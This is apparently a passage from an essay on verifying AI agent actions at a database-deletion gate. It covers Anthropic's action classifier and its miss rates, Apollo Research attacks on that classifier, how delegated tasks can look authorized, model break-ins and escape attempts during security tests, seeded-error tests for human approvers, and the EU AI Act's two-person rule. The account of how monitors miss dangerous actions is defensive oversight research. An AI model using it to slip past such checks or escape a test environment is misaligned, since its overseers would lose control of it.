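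When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks authorized even if the user never approved it. Anthropic's classifier therefore also checks the task when the first agent delegates it. For the same reason, a verifier at the deletion gate should get the engineer's original request directly from the release service.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Comparing two answers reveals a problem when they differ, but it can't catch an error that both models share. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old,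 but the pattern is a reason to doubt that a verifier is independent just because it comes from another company.

Giving the verifier better information may help more. After Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by adding facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. A verifier for the deletion should likewise get its list of tables directly from db-41.

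How a company combines two checks also matters. Anthropic's classifier quickly checks each action, then reasons more carefully about any it flags.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

The second pass cleared about 95% of the false alarms, but it also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first pass had caught. The figures for dangerous actions come from only 52 cases. That trade is reasonable for everyday commands, because the first pass alone would wrongly stop about 510 of 6,000 commands a day. At the same rate, 40 deletion requests a day would produce three or four false alarms. A company can handle that many, so at the deletion gate a second model should be able to add a stop but not remove one.

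Models can search more records than people could read, but they can only find problems in the records they are given. After the break-ins during its security tests, Anthropic used a model to search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set later, while preparing material for METR, an outside research group, and it contained a fourth incident. For the next search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

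### When the engineer finds a mismatch

Suppose the engineer sees that a refund program is still connected to db-41. She should refuse to approve the deletion and leave the program alone, just as a verifier leaves a shut valve shut. She could move the program to db-47 herself and approve the deletion five minutes later, but if she has read the log correctly, the list of programs from step 1 was incomplete, and others may be missing from it too.

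An engineer who refuses a request should tell the person responsible for the plan what she expected and what she found. That person finds out why the list was incomplete, and the agent repeats the affected steps. A different engineer then checks the new request, because the first may be satisfied once her own objection is resolved.

The refusal should also end the run. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent is instructed to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The session is referred to a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. That works for routine coding, where a wrong block means one retry. At the deletion gate, an agent looking for another way forward might go on to step 12 and cancel the old server with the database still on it. Anthropic responds more strictly when a model tries to escape from a test environment. According to its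 *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Testing the approvers

Seeded errors can show whether anyone is checking, which a record full of approvals can't show. Anthropic in effect used one when it replaced a single command in each tester's session. At the deletion gate, a seeded request might name db-47 or concern a decoy database whose copy lacks a table. The release service has a list of the seeded requests and deletes nothing for them, whatever the approver decides.

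The number of seeds the company needs depends on the standard it chooses. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that an approver catches at least 90% of seeded errors. Someone who catches exactly 90% will catch n in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. This is 5.2% for 28 seeds and first falls below 5% at 29, where it is 4.7%, so the approver has to catch 29 out of 29. The company can allow a miss or two if it uses more seeds.

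| Seeds | Misses allowed | Chance that someone who catches 95% passes | Chance that someone who catches 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 41% | 88% |

The shortest test would therefore fail nearly half of the people who catch 98% of errors. If five approvers share 40 real requests and two seeds a day, each needs about 15 weeks to receive 29 seeds and more than 30 weeks to receive 61. Pooling everyone's results is quicker, but a pooled rate of 90% could come from four people who catch 98% and one who catches 58%.

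A few seeded errors are enough to identify a reviewer who is barely checking. Someone who catches 14% of errors, like Anthropic's testers, has less than a 1 in 300 chance of catching all of the first three.

The company also has to count how often each approver refuses a sound request, because someone who refused everything would catch every seed. Seeding may also raise the detection rate. With two seeds a day, about one request in 21 contains a fault, whereas the earlier example assumed one wrong deletion in 500. People catch a larger share of faults when faults are more common, so detection could fall again if the company stopped seeding. The result covers only the kinds of error that the company planted, so the company should base new seeds on mistakes its agents have actually made.

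Each approver should get their own results, since partners in the Berlin experiments kept checking when they expected individual feedback. When an approver misses an error, it would help to show them which lookup would have revealed it.

Rotating approvers can keep them from growing too trusting of one team or its agents, as may have happened with the government inspector on the N-Prime satellite. The person who approved the plan should not also release the deletion, because they have already accepted the reasoning behind it. But someone new to the database might not know that a billing program runs once a month, so rotating among four or five people who know the system is better than drawing from the whole company.

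### A legal requirement for two people

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires a second person for one use of AI, remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person's face on camera footage. An organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, so the exception could cover many of the most likely users.

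The requirement does not apply yet, because in July 2026 the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

Article 14 doesn't define "separately". One of the Act's recitals, which help in interpreting it, allows the system's operator to be one of the two verifiers and suggests that automatic logs may be enough to record both verifications. The operator could therefore tell a colleague "that's him" before the colleague checks, and the log would still show two confirmations.

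*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the difficulty of balancing simple checklists, which may be ineffective, against empirical tests, which take a lot of resources. A checklist could confirm that two trained people had signed. To find out whether the second person adds anything, an organization could mix known false matches into the cases they review and count how many each person rejects before seeing the other's answer.
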